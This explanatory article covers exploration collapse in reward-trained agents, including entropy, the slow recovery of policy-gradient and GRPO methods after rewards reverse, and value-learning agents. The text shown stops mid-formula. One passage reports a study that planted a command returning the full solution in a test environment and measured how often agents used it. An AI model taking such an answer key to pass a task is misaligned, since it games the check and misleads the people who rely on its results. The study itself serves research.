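# How reward-trained agents stop exploring, and whether new errors make them start again

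## What it means for an agent to stop exploring

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and giving the results a score, called the reward. Training makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely, and since probabilities have to add up to one, other actions become less likely. Many agents end up with one response that works and hardly ever try another, which is called exploration collapse. This may do no harm while the response keeps working. If it stops working, the question is whether the failure itself makes the agent start exploring again.

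Suppose a coding agent, a language model that types commands into a terminal, has always written its output to a folder called /workspace, and one day that folder is read-only. The agent could still finish the same task, for instance by restoring write access first, but it might instead keep sending the command that failed. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a set of tests on changed software, and its real runs show both kinds of behaviour. In one test the environment blocked nohup, a command for keeping a program running in the background. One run of the model GPT-5.4-mini read the log, found the obstacle and started its server without nohup. Another run of the same model on the same task kept issuing launch commands that used nohup, so the difference lay in which of its possible responses the model happened to produce.

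### Policy, reward, advantage and entropy

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the smallest action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), but it is often more useful to treat a whole command as one action. The coding agent's policy might give "write to /workspace" a probability of 0.99 and "write somewhere else" 0.01. The reward might be 1 if the finished work passes its tests and 0 if it fails. This reward gives no information about the actions the agent didn't take, so the agent can learn about them only by taking them. Exploration means trying actions other than the one the agent currently judges best, in order to learn their results.

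Most of the training methods in use for language models work with a relative score, the advantage, which is how much better an action did than the policy's average in the same situation. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard form as a difference between two values:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected total reward when the policy chooses the action. Suppose writing to /workspace earns a reward of 1 and writing elsewhere earns 0. A policy that chooses each half the time averages 0.5, so writing to /workspace has an advantage of +0.5. Once the policy picks /workspace 99 times in 100, its average is 0.99 and the advantage of the same action is only +0.01. The advantage shrinks because the policy's average has risen close to 1, while the reward for the action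 is still 1.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of two training methods common in this field. PPO alternates between acting and updating the policy. Each update raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of actions with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction per round, such as 20 percent. PPO estimates the advantage using a learned value function, which predicts V(s), and designers can add an entropy bonus to keep the policy exploring.

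Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value function. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the advantage then depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others in its group, which is why GRPO often runs with many more samples per prompt. If six of eight answers pass, the average is 0.75, and each passing answer beats it by 0.25 before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the rewards give the update no direction.

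Policy entropy puts a number on how spread out the policy's probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum runs over all the actions available in the situation. A 50/50 choice between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, a 99/1 choice has about 0.08 bits, and a policy that always takes the same action has zero. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, also reports 2 to the power of H, which can be read as the effective number of actions and is 2 for the 50/50 choice and about 1.06 for the 99/1 choice. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the two entropies are 0.69 and 0.056, so figures from different papers can be compared only if they use the same units. A policy in the 99/1 state is in a corner, meaning that nearly all its probability is on one action.

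Reward training tends to concentrate a policy's probability on a few actions through a feedback loop. Rewarded actions become more likely, so the agent samples alternatives less often, and they have fewer chances to earn reward. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) documents this loop in a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps.

A fall of that size can matter more than it seems, because it is an average over small decisions and a task is a long chain of them. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents for long research tasks, warns that a modest drop in entropy per action can mean a much larger drop over whole attempts. Suppose an agent makes twenty independent choices in a row, each with a 90/10 split between two actions. The effective number of actions per choice is about 1.4, and the effective number of distinct routes through the task is roughly 670. If each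 split sharpens to 99/1, the number of actions per choice falls only to 1.06, but the number of routes falls to about 3.

High entropy doesn't prove that an agent is exploring either. An agent that responded to the read-only error by typing random characters would have high entropy but learn nothing about other folders. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes a training failure of this kind in language models, "entropy explosion", in which noise overwhelms the learning signal, and notes that existing fixes for collapse can cause it. Renewed exploration therefore has to mean trying real alternatives again after a period of settled behaviour, not just acting more randomly.

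### When stopping is the right thing to do

It can be reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, because exploration gives up reward now for a possible gain later. Suppose the usual method earns 0.8 on every task, while an untested alternative has a 10 percent chance of earning 1 every time and otherwise earns 0 every time. Trying the alternative once has an expected reward of 0.1, which is 0.7 less than the usual method earns. If the alternative turns out to be better, the agent gains 0.2 on every later task, so the expected gain before the trial is 0.02 per later task. The trial therefore raises expected total reward only if more than 35 tasks remain after it.

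If the alternative failed in that one trial and the world does not change, trying it again only loses reward. An agent that keeps trying it once in every hundred tasks loses an average of 0.008 per task indefinitely. Noisy rewards would require more trials before giving up, but the same reasoning applies. The calculation changes if an old result might be out of date.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, build a formal theory on this contrast. In the standard view of reinforcement learning, the agent looks for the best policy and can stop learning once it has found one. Their continual version covers problems in which the best agents never stop learning. They prove that any agent can be described as searching through a set of simpler behaviours. The search either goes on forever or eventually settles on one of those behaviours for good.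 Whether settling is a mistake depends on the environment, because a fixed behaviour that is optimal in one environment can be very bad in another.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a policy has converged or collapsed. *Long-MDR* distinguishes the two because a policy can look finished when it has only become too narrow to find anything better. It therefore diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling after reward has levelled off. This is a sensible test, but an agent that has found the best possible answer also shows falling entropy and flat reward. The test therefore works only where there is some reason to think a higher reward is within reach.

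### Three abilities under one name

Researchers use the word "exploration" for several abilities, and an agent can have some without the others. One is the ability to do different things when started many times on the same task. Entropy at the starting point is relevant to this ability, and so is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. If every attempt is a copy of the first, ten attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one.

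An agent searches within a single task if, after a command fails, its next command differs in a way that matters. This doesn't require randomness. An agent that follows a fixed rule such as "try /workspace, then /tmp, then the home folder" has zero entropy and behaves identically on every run, but it still searches. An agent that picks a folder by coin toss at the start and then keeps trying only that folder varies across attempts but doesn't search within any of them.

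Plasticity is a network's remaining ability to learn something new when training continues. It is a property of the network rather than of its current behaviour. An agent that almost always chooses one folder may have a network that would quickly learn to use another if someone trained it on worked examples. Reward alone could hardly teach it this, because the agent almost never takes the action that would earn the reward. In principle, behaviour can also stay varied while the network loses plasticity, responding less and less to training.

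Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) show in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* how a single success rate can hide these differences. They fine-tuned two versions of one language model, one on a broad range of terminal tasks and the other on the narrower tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated apps. They then tested both on AppWorld, with a command planted in the environment that would return the complete solution. The narrowly trained version solved more tasks at the first attempt (44.2 percent against 34.5) but slightly fewer when given ten attempts (65.8 percent against 69.0). It also used the planted command less often, in 3.7 percent of runs against 6.3. The first-attempt rate alone would have shown only an improvement. However, the gap at ten attempts is small, and both versions were trained on selected successful runs rather than by a method like PPO.

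### Weights that change and weights that do not

How an agent can respond to failure depends on whether its network keeps training after deployment. In some systems it does, and an algorithm such as PPO uses the rewards the agent receives to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Repeated failures can then change the agent's policy, and the change carries over to later tasks.

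A frozen agent has weights that no longer change, but it can still respond to changes in its context, which is the text or history it reads while acting, including its past actions, their results and any stored notes. A policy gives probabilities for each situation, and "start of the task" and "start of the task, plus an error message about a read-only folder" are different situations. The policy may put nearly all its probability on one action in the first situation but not in the second. Whether a frozen agent can recover from an error therefore depends on the behaviour that earlier training left in place for situations with that kind of error.

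Under the definition from Abel and colleagues, whether an agent has stopped searching depends on the set of behaviours we describe it as searching through. An agent with frozen weights has stopped searching through possible weight settings, but it may still switch between simple habits, such as always writing to one particular folder, as its context grows. Both descriptions are correct, and arguments about whether a frozen model can "learn" from its mistakes often depend on which one people pick. Without stored notes, though, the agent can't carry what it works out in one task into the next.

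### What kind of news reaches the agent

Whether new errors restart exploration depends on which ability is in question, whether the agent's weights still change, and what kind of evidence the agent receives.

An agent gets evidence most easily when its settled action has got worse, as with the read-only folder, because it keeps taking that action and so runs into the bad result. If training continues, the lower reward enters the update, but the update still needs a sampled alternative to favour. For an agent whose weights are frozen, the lower reward makes a difference only if some sign of it appears in the context, such as a "permission denied" message. A test that runs and fails after the agent has finished leaves no such sign.

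An improvement in an untried action is much harder to detect. If a second folder on a far faster disk becomes available while /workspace keeps working as before, the agent gets no error and no drop in reward. It will find the faster disk by trial only if it still tries alternatives occasionally. An agent that has fully collapsed onto /workspace will miss it even if its weights are still being updated, because more training on the same action only yields more data about that action.

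Evidence can also come as an observation with no reward attached. For example, a file listing might contain a note that output now belongs in a different folder. An agent that acted on the note before anything failed would never meet the error. Results from Engländer and colleagues suggest that current agents often see such hints but fail to act on them. In their AppWorld test, gpt-oss-120b saw the help text for the planted solution command in 97.54 percent of runs but called the command in only 0.53 percent. An agent trained not to cheat might ignore an answer key on purpose, so these figures may exaggerate how often agents ignore an innocent note about folders. They still show that putting useful information in front of an agent is not enough to change what it does.

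## How policy-gradient learning settles on one action, and how slowly a reversed reward undoes it

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO adjust a policy's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. When a response stops working, how fast they drop it depends mostly on how rare the alternatives have become. The simplest example is a bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions and receives a reward after each choice.

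### Why a rare action learns slowly

The policy keeps a number for each action, its score (the technical term is "logit"), and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b)

Here θ(a) is the score of action a, π(a) is its probability, and the sum runs over all actions. A small rise in the score of a raises a's own probability at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of each other action b at the rate π(a)π(b). To get the effect on the expected reward V, multiply each of these changes by the reward of the action concerned and add them up:

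π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b) r(b) = π(a) × (r(a) − V) = π(a) × A(a)

Gradient ascent changes each action's score in proportion to this quantity, which is the action's probability times its advantage. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove the same rule for tasks with many situations, where the change is also multiplied by how often the policy reaches the situation.

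The probability factor makes the scores of rare actions rise slowly, even when those actions are the best ones. Suppose one folder earns 1 and another earns 0. If the policy picks the better folder half the time, that folder's advantage is 0.5 and its score rises at 0.25 per unit of training. If the policy picks it once in a thousand times, its advantage is almost 1, but its score rises at about 0.001, 250 times slower.

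Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that any nearly deterministic softmax policy, good or bad, has a gradient close to zero. A small gradient is therefore no evidence that the agent has found a good policy.

### What a reversed reward costs

Suppose an agent has learned to write to /workspace, and then the rewards change so that another folder is better by an amount D. Call the probability of the other folder p. Its advantage is now (1 − p)D, and the advantage of /workspace is −pD. The two scores move at +p(1 − p)D and −p(1 − p)D, so the gap between them closes at 2Dp(1 − p). Softmax turns movement in the gap into movement in p with another factor of p(1 − p), which gives

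dp/dt = 2D p²(1 − p)²

where t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. Integrating from p up to one half gives the time until the agent chooses the better folder half the time:

T = (1/(2D)) × [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)]

For D = 1 the results are:

| Starting probability of the better action | Gap between the two scores | Time to reach 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 |
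| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 5,009 |

The gap between the scores grows by only 2.3 from one row to the next, but the time grows about tenfold. With a learning rate of 0.1, the middle row corresponds to roughly 5,060 updates, or ten times as many if the other folder is better by 0.1 instead of 1.

The success rate barely rises for most of this time. Starting from a probability of 0.001, the agent takes half of the 506 units to reach 0.002. After 452 units it still picks the better folder only 1 percent of the time, and it then needs just 54 more to reach 50 percent. Someone watching the success rate could easily conclude that the agent was not learning.

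The speed in the formula is the same for p as for 1 − p, so with exact gradients and equal gaps, the recovery takes as long as the collapse did. If /workspace used to be better by 1, training took 54 units to reduce the other folder's probability from 50 percent to 1 percent, and another 452 to reduce it to 0.1 percent. The extra training raised the average reward by only 0.009 but made the later recovery more than nine times as long.

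Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, prove a general version for two actions. If an agent starts from an even split and makes n policy-gradient updates in favour of one action, it needs at least n updates in the opposite direction to get back. The return takes longer if the learning rate shrinks. When the rate falls as one over the square root of the number of updates, the return takes at least 3n − 4√n + 1 updates, or about 29,600 to undo 10,000. This is because the total distance covered grows with the square root of the number of updates, so covering the same distance again on the way back brings the total to about 4n updates.

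The slowness comes from the update rule rather than the problem itself. Laroche and Tachet des Combes also study a cross-entropy update, which raises the score of the action with the highest estimated value by an amount proportional to how far that action's probability is from 1. If that action is rare, it gets nearly the largest possible step. Undoing n updates takes at most 2 + (1/η) ln(1 + 2ηn) updates, where η is the learning rate, or about 12 for n = 10,000 and η = 1. However, the rule needs a value estimate for every action, including those the agent no longer tries. If those estimates are out of date, the rule will quickly push the policy in the wrong direction.

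Delays can also compound when one decision depends on another. Laroche and Tachet des Combes describe a chain of n decisions in which each is worth changing only after the next has changed. Policy gradient needs at least 2^(n−1) updates to correct the first decision. They acknowledge that this thought experiment exaggerates the problem, partly because it requires enormous rewards. In their simulations on a more ordinary chain task, policy gradient still took much longer than the cross-entropy updates to recover from an early preference for a quick reward.

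### How worse actions protect a mediocre favourite

With two actions, the better one always gains probability, however slowly, but with three or more it can lose probability to a worse one. Suppose /workspace earns 0.9, a second folder earns 1.0, and a third choice, such as a mistyped path, earns 0.1. The policy picks them with probabilities 0.989, 0.001 and 0.01. The mistyped path lowers the average reward to 0.8921, slightly below 0.9, so /workspace has a positive advantage of 0.0079 even though a better folder exists.

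Multiplying by the probabilities shows that the score of /workspace rises at 0.0078 and that of the best folder at 0.0001, about 72 times more slowly. Probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so the best folder becomes less likely even as its score rises. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) calls this self-trapping. In this example, once the policy is close to the corner, the best folder gains on /workspace only if it is at least about four times as likely as the mistyped path.

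An agent that starts exploring again by acting more randomly will mostly try bad actions, and each bad result makes its preferred action look better by comparison. Extra randomness can therefore strengthen the preference it was meant to weaken, unless the agent also finds the better alternative often enough.

A simulation by Mei and colleagues shows what can happen when the action a policy strongly favours has a low reward. The rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts at (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), so it nearly always picks the worst action. It leaves that action quickly. If the best action is ignored, the move to the 0.9 action should take about 40 iterations by the two-action formula, at their step size of 0.4. But the 0.9 action starts five times as likely as the best one, and its score initially rises more than four times as fast, so the policy settles near it and needs more than 7,000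 iterations to escape. When they swap the first two starting probabilities, the policy is close to the optimum after 100 iterations. Mei and Osband repeat the slow run in their 2026 paper and get the same figure of over 7,000.

In this run, the failure restarted the search, but the search ended at the most familiar acceptable alternative. The wait can also be much longer, as in another simulation from the 2020 paper, with five actions, where the policy spent about 8 million iterations near a suboptimal corner.

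Both simulations use exact gradients, as if the agent averaged over endless trials before each update. Under that assumption, the policy is certain to converge on the best action, and the shortfall in reward after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t. But the bound that Mei and colleagues proved on this shortfall also contains a factor of 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. If all actions start out equally likely, c is at least one over the number of actions. After a reward reversal, the agent starts out strongly favoring an action that is no longer the best, so c might be 0.001 and the factor a million.

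### Learning from samples

A real agent learns from the actions it happens to take, so a rare alternative might never come up. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, introduce the committal rate to measure this danger. Suppose the agent happens to sample the same action at every step. The action's probability approaches 1, and the probability left for everything else shrinks. If the remainder shrinks like 1/t^α after t updates, the committal rate is α. (Formally, it is the supremum of the values of α for which t^α × (1 − π(a)) stays bounded.)

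Their theorem is that an algorithm learning from its own samples is guaranteed to converge to the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. Two cases show why the limit is 1. If the remainder is 1/t from the second step on, the chance of taking the same action through step T is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which equals 1/T. This approaches zero as T grows, so the agent eventually tries something else. If the remainder is 1/t², the same product never falls below one half, so the agent has a 50 percent chance of never trying anything else.

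Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. A rate of at most 1 does not guarantee that an algorithm learns, since one that never updates has a rate of zero. The theorem also assumes that rewards are positive, noiseless and fixed. Still, the committal rate helps describe how much probability an agent has left for other actions when rewards do change. After 10,000 samples of one action, the combined probability of the others is on the order of 1 in 10,000 if the rate is 1, and practically zero if that probability shrinks exponentially.

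Mei and colleagues also prove that, within a broad class of algorithms, one without outside information can either converge to the best action with certainty, but no faster than 1/t, or converge faster with some chance of getting stuck permanently. They use this trade-off to explain why PPO and similar methods can give very different results with different random seeds, and they recommend running several copies and keeping the best. If one run fails 30 percent of the time, five independent runs all fail only 0.24 percent of the time. Running several copies helps developers choose an agent before deployment, but it does little for a single agent that has already settled on an action when the reward changes.

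### When every answer in the group fails

GRPO has a further problem when the agent's preferred answer starts to fail, because every advantage is zero in a group where all the answers fail. Suppose the preferred answer now always fails, an alternative with probability 0.001 always succeeds, and each group has 16 answers. The chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6 percent. In the other 98.4 percent of groups, all 16 answers fail and the rewards don't change the policy.

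When successes are rare, GRPO gives each one a lot of weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with pass/fail rewards, the advantage of a correct answer is the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to correct ones. One success among 16 answers therefore gets √15, or about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. A lucky guess would get the same advantage if it were the only success.

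*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that a pass/fail update points from the incorrect answers towards the correct ones, with a strength equal to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For one success in 16, this is 0.24. Averaged over all groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes the two scores in the reversal example approach each other almost four times as fast as under the plain gradient, but all of the progress comes from about one group in 63.

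The clipping rule that GRPO takes from PPO then limits how much each success can raise an action's probability. If a round can raise it by about 20 percent of its current value, an action at 0.001 goes to 0.0012. At that pace, reaching 0.5 takes more than 30 rounds in which the agent samples that action.

PPO's baseline, by contrast, is a learned value function, which predicts a reward of about 1 after /workspace has succeeded for a long time. When /workspace starts to fail, each failure at first has an advantage of about −1, so the agent gets a learning signal even before it finds the alternative.

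When the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, however, that signal hardly changes it. When an agent samples an action a with advantage A, that action's score changes by A × (1 − π(a)), and the score of each other action b changes by −A × π(b). Suppose the agent samples a favourite with probability 0.999, gets an advantage of −1, and has only one alternative. The favourite's score drops by 0.001 and the alternative's rises by 0.001, so the gap between them shrinks by 0.002 from 6.9. With several alternatives, each one's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most.

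The signal also fades, because the value function is learning too and its prediction falls as the failures continue. If the prediction drops by a tenth with each update, the failures close the gap by only 0.02 in total at a learning rate of 1. After that, the value function predicts failure, so a failure's advantage is close to zero and progress again depends on rare successes. The average speed is the same throughout, because a baseline doesn't change the average update, only whether it comes through common failures or rare successes.

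Keeping the baseline high permanently is an unsafe fix. Mei and colleagues show in their 2021 paper that if a natural-gradient method uses a baseline above the best possible reward, every action, including the best one, loses probability whenever the agent takes it, so the policy never settles on one action. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a fixed reference that avoids this by giving correct answers +1 and incorrect ones −1. It proves that the update from a group whose samples all failed then raises, locally, the chance that at least one of the group's samples succeeds. In the reversal example, this update gives the same small push of 0.002 as before, but the push doesn't fade as the failures continue.

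A tiny gradient can still be much more useful than a gradient of exactly zero, because many deep learning optimizers rescale gradients and can turn a small but steady one into a step of normal size. But in a large network that trains on many prompts at once, the gradients from other prompts may outweigh the small one.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several other proposals for dealing with the wasted computation, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards unanimous groups and samples new ones. This keeps the training batch informative but doesn't make the alternative easier to find. At a probability of 0.001, the agent still needs an average of 1,000 answers for each success. Another approach in the survey has a language model reflect on failed answers and repair them, then trains the policy on the repaired versions. That could introduce an action the agent almost never samples, but it requires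 extra computation.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between relative performance and the share of problems on which every answer failed, measured across checkpoints of two GRPO variants. This fits the idea that all-failed groups hold learning back, but a weaker model would also fail more problems completely, so the correlation is weak evidence of cause.

Partial credit can get learning started in a group where every answer fails, but *CoRPO* (2025) points out that it can also lead GRPO to give a failed answer a positive advantage because it is less bad than the rest. If fifteen answers score −1 and one scores −0.9, that one gets a normalised advantage of 3.9, the same as a real success would in its place. This helps if the less bad answer is a step towards a working solution, but otherwise the agent settles on a new response that also fails.

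### Entropy bonuses

The most common way to keep a policy from settling on one action is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. In the bandit case, the agent then maximises the average of r(a) − τ ln π(a), where τ sets the strength of the bonus. The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to e^(r(a)/τ), so every action's probability stays above zero.

The main benefit of an entropy bonus when rewards reverse is that recovery time no longer depends on how long the agent trained beforehand. With a bonus of strength τ = 0.2 and a reward gap of 1 between two actions, the policy settles at a probability of about 0.7 percent for the worse action and stays there. If the rewards then swap, integrating the modified update gives a recovery time of about 45 units, whether the agent had trained for a thousand units or a million. Mei and colleagues found that a bonus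 of the same strength made convergence far faster in the five-action simulation that took 8 million iterations without it.

The entropy bonus permanently biases the policy, by an amount that depends on the size of the rewards. When the gap between the two actions is only 0.1, the same bonus leaves the better action with just 62 percent of the probability. Reducing τ to 0.05 would mostly fix that, but with a gap of 1 the worse action's probability would then settle at about two in a billion, so in practice the agent would almost never try it. Mei and colleagues add that an entropy bonus doesn't depend on what the agent is uncertain about. It maintains the probability of a well-tested bad action just as it does that of an untested one.

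Agarwal and colleagues study a stronger alternative to the entropy bonus, the log barrier, whose penalty goes to infinity as any action's probability goes to zero. The entropy bonus's push on a rare action is multiplied by that action's probability, so it fades as the probability nears zero, while the barrier's push does not. With a barrier weight of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1 between two actions, the worse action's probability settles at about 4.8 percent. The agent then loses nearly 5 percent of its reward for as long as nothing changes, which may be worthwhile in an unstable environment and wasteful in a stable one.

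### Natural gradients

The natural gradient removes the probability factor. Agarwal and colleagues show that, for a softmax policy with a separate score for each action, each update adds the action's advantage, times the learning rate, to its score. In the two-action reversal, the gap between the two scores therefore closes at a constant speed D. With D = 1, recovery takes 4.6 units from a probability of 0.01, 6.9 from 0.001 and 9.2 from 0.0001, compared with 54, 506 and 5,009 for the plain gradient.

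This comparison makes the natural gradient look better than it is, because the natural gradient also collapses much faster. After 506 units of training past the midpoint, the plain gradient leaves the alternative with a probability of 0.001, while the natural gradient leaves it with about 10⁻²²⁰. The natural gradient would still recover in another 506 units if gradients were exact, but with samples it would never try the alternative again.

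The 2021 analysis by Mei and colleagues confirms that the sampled natural gradient has an infinite committal rate and, with positive probability, settles on a wrong action forever, even when rewards are fixed. The natural gradient is therefore useful for escaping a shallow corner when the agent has reliable information about every action, but it is a poor way to learn from the agent's own samples without further protection.

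### The delightful gradient

A newer proposal changes how much each sampled action counts. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, multiplies each term of the update by a gate between 0 and 1:

w = σ(A × ℓ / η), with ℓ = −ln π(a)

Here σ is the logistic function, ℓ is the action's surprisal, which is large for rare actions, and η is a temperature that Osband sets to 1. He calls the product A × ℓ "delight". An action with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9, so its gate is 0.999 if its advantage is +1 and 0.001 if its advantage is −1. The method thus keeps rare successes and almost ignores rare failures. For an action the policy nearly always takes, ℓ is near zero, so the gate stays near σ(0), which is one half.

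Ignoring rare failures weakens the trap that worse actions create. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.989, 0.001 and 0.01, the plain gradient widens the favourite's lead over the best folder by 0.0077 per unit. The gate reduces the weight of the mistyped path to 0.025, so the lead widens by only 0.0001. At a temperature of zero, the gate drops every action with a negative advantage, and the best folder starts to gain on the favourite.

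Mei and Osband prove that the time the zero-temperature version of the delightful gradient takes to escape the region near a bad corner grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the favourite's probability to the best action's. For the plain gradient, that time can be exponential. The result requires the best action to have a fair share of the probability that the favourite doesn't take. In simulations with three actions, they shrank the best action's advantage over the favourite from 0.5 to 0.01. The delightful gradient's escape time grew roughly in proportion to one over that advantage, and the plain gradient's grew faster.

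At the same learning rate, the gate never speeds up the plain two-action reversal. Putting it into the earlier derivation multiplies the speed by (1 − p)w₁ + pw₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the gates of the better and worse action, and neither gate can exceed 1. The escape bound also contains a factor of one over the total probability of all actions except the favourite, which is 1/p again when there are two actions. The delightful gradient removes the harm done by worse actions, but it can't make a rare action come up more often.

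The experiment closest to a reversed reward uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Mei and Osband trained a network to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps. They then trained it for 10,000 steps with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With the plain gradient, the network made more errors at the end the longer the wrong training had lasted. With the delightful gradient, the error was about the same regardless of how long the wrong training had lasted.

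Escape from self-trapping can't be the whole explanation, because every wrong digit earns 0, so no action is worse than a wrong favourite. A more likely reason is another effect that Osband describes. Most of the plain gradient's update comes from images the network already gets right, which here are the ones that show the favourite digit, and the gate shifts some of the update to the other images. The result is encouraging for networks that face many different situations, although the corner was created by supervised labels, not rewards.

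When situations share weights, the gate can also do harm. Mei and Osband construct an example with two equally likely situations and one parameter that sets the probability p of a risky action in both. The risky action earns +10 in one situation and −100 in the other, and the safe action earns 0 in both. The average reward is −45p, so the best policy never takes the risk, and the plain gradient drives p to zero. The zero-temperature delightful gradient settles at p = 1/11, because it drops the large negative advantage in one situation and keeps the small positive one in the other. The agent then keeps losing about 4.1 per decision on average. With the temperature at 1, p settles near 0.116, which is slightly worse.

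Osband reports that the method beat PPO and other baselines at training a small transformer to reverse sequences of tokens, and that its lead grew on harder versions of the task. He leaves open whether the result holds for sparse rewards and large language models. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) notes that the scale and baseline of the advantage matter more for this method than for the ordinary gradient, so combining it with GRPO's normalised advantages would need testing. The combination would still not help with all-failed groups, because the gate would be multiplying an advantage of zero.

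## Value-learning agents: which errors they notice, and how search can be restarted on purpose

A value-learning agent stores an estimate of the reward that each action earns and takes the action with the highest estimate. After each try, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward it received:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the stored value of action a, r is the reward and α is the step size. The difference r − Q(a) is the prediction error. The stored values of all other actions stay the same. In tasks with many situations, the agent stores a value for each action in each situation and adds the value of the next situation to the reward, but the principle is the same.

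An agent that always takes the action it values most highly never tries anything else on purpose, so designers usually add random actions. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest value. Designers usually start training with a high ε and then lower it. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, for example, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues lower ε during the first 2 percent of training on Atari games and then hold it at 1 percent or, in some runs, at zero.

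### Bad news reopens the choice, good news often does not

Suppose an agent with a step size of 0.1 has stored values of 1.0 for action A and 0.5 for action B. If A's reward drops to 0, each try multiplies A's stored value by 0.9. After six tries it is 0.53 and after seven it is 0.48, so the agent switches to B.

If A's reward drops only to 0.6, A's stored value falls towards 0.6 and never reaches B's stored value of 0.5. The agent stays with A even if B is now worth 0.8, because nothing corrects the outdated value for B. If A's reward stays the same while B's rises to 2, the agent gets no prediction error.

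Random actions solve both problems, but slowly. In both cases, the agent must try B four times before B's stored value overtakes A's. With ε at 1 percent and random actions split evenly between A and B, the agent tries B once every 200 steps on average, so four tries take about 800 steps.

| Change | No random actions | 1 percent random actions |
|---|---|---|
| A falls from 1.0 to 0 | switches after 7 tries | switches after about 7 tries |
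| A falls to 0.6, B is now worth 0.8 | never switches | about 800 steps |
| B rises from 0.5 to 2 | never switches | about 800 steps |

Worse rewards from the chosen action can therefore make the agent switch without any randomness, if they lower that action's estimated value below the stored value of an alternative. Better rewards from an action the agent never tries can't cause such a switch, because the agent doesn't observe them.

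When lower-than-expected rewards make the agent switch actions, its search can go beyond the second-best action, because it tries actions in descending order of stored value. Suppose the rewards for A and B both drop to 0 and a third action has a stored value of 0.3. The agent alternates between A and B as their stored values fall, and after 17 failures it tries the third action.

The number of tries in the first row, seven, also doesn't depend on how long the agent trained, because A's stored value levels off at 1.0 and even a million more successes wouldn't change it. A softmax policy, by contrast, takes longer to recover the longer it has trained.

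With a decaying ε, the other two rows depend on training time again. Suppose ε is 10/t at step t, which makes it 0.1 percent at step 10,000. If B improves then, the expected number of tries of B reaches four after another 12,300 steps. If B improves at step 100,000, reaching four takes another 123,000 steps. A constant ε avoids this, but the agent keeps losing an average of 0.0025 reward per step if ε is 1 percent and B is still worth 0.5.

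### A blocked path and a new shortcut

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested both kinds of news in small mazes. His Dyna-Q agent learns a model of the maze as it moves, recording where each action led and what reward it earned. Between real moves, it updates its stored values using simulated moves from this model. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

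In the blocking experiment, the agent had 1,000 steps to learn a short path. Sutton then blocked that path and opened a longer one. Dyna-Q found the new path after an average of about 800 steps over 50 runs. It always took the action with the highest stored value, so it left the old path without making random moves. Each bump into the new wall corrected the model, and the simulated moves spread the lower values back along the old route until other directions had higher values.

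Sutton built an agent with a separate policy and value function, as in PPO, and it earned almost no reward after the path closed. This fits the slow recovery of policy-based learners, although one maze is weak evidence.

In the shortcut experiment, only a long path was available for the first 3,000 steps. Sutton then opened a shorter one and left the long path open. Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. Its model still had a wall there, so more planning kept producing the old route. Random moves would hardly have helped, because a shortcut usually takes several unusual moves in a row. If it takes five, and the agent picks one of four directions at random on 10 percent of its moves, the chance of making all five is about one in 100 million per attempt.

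Sutton's modified agent, Dyna-Q+, did find the shortcut. It adds a bonus to the reward in its value updates:

r + κ√n

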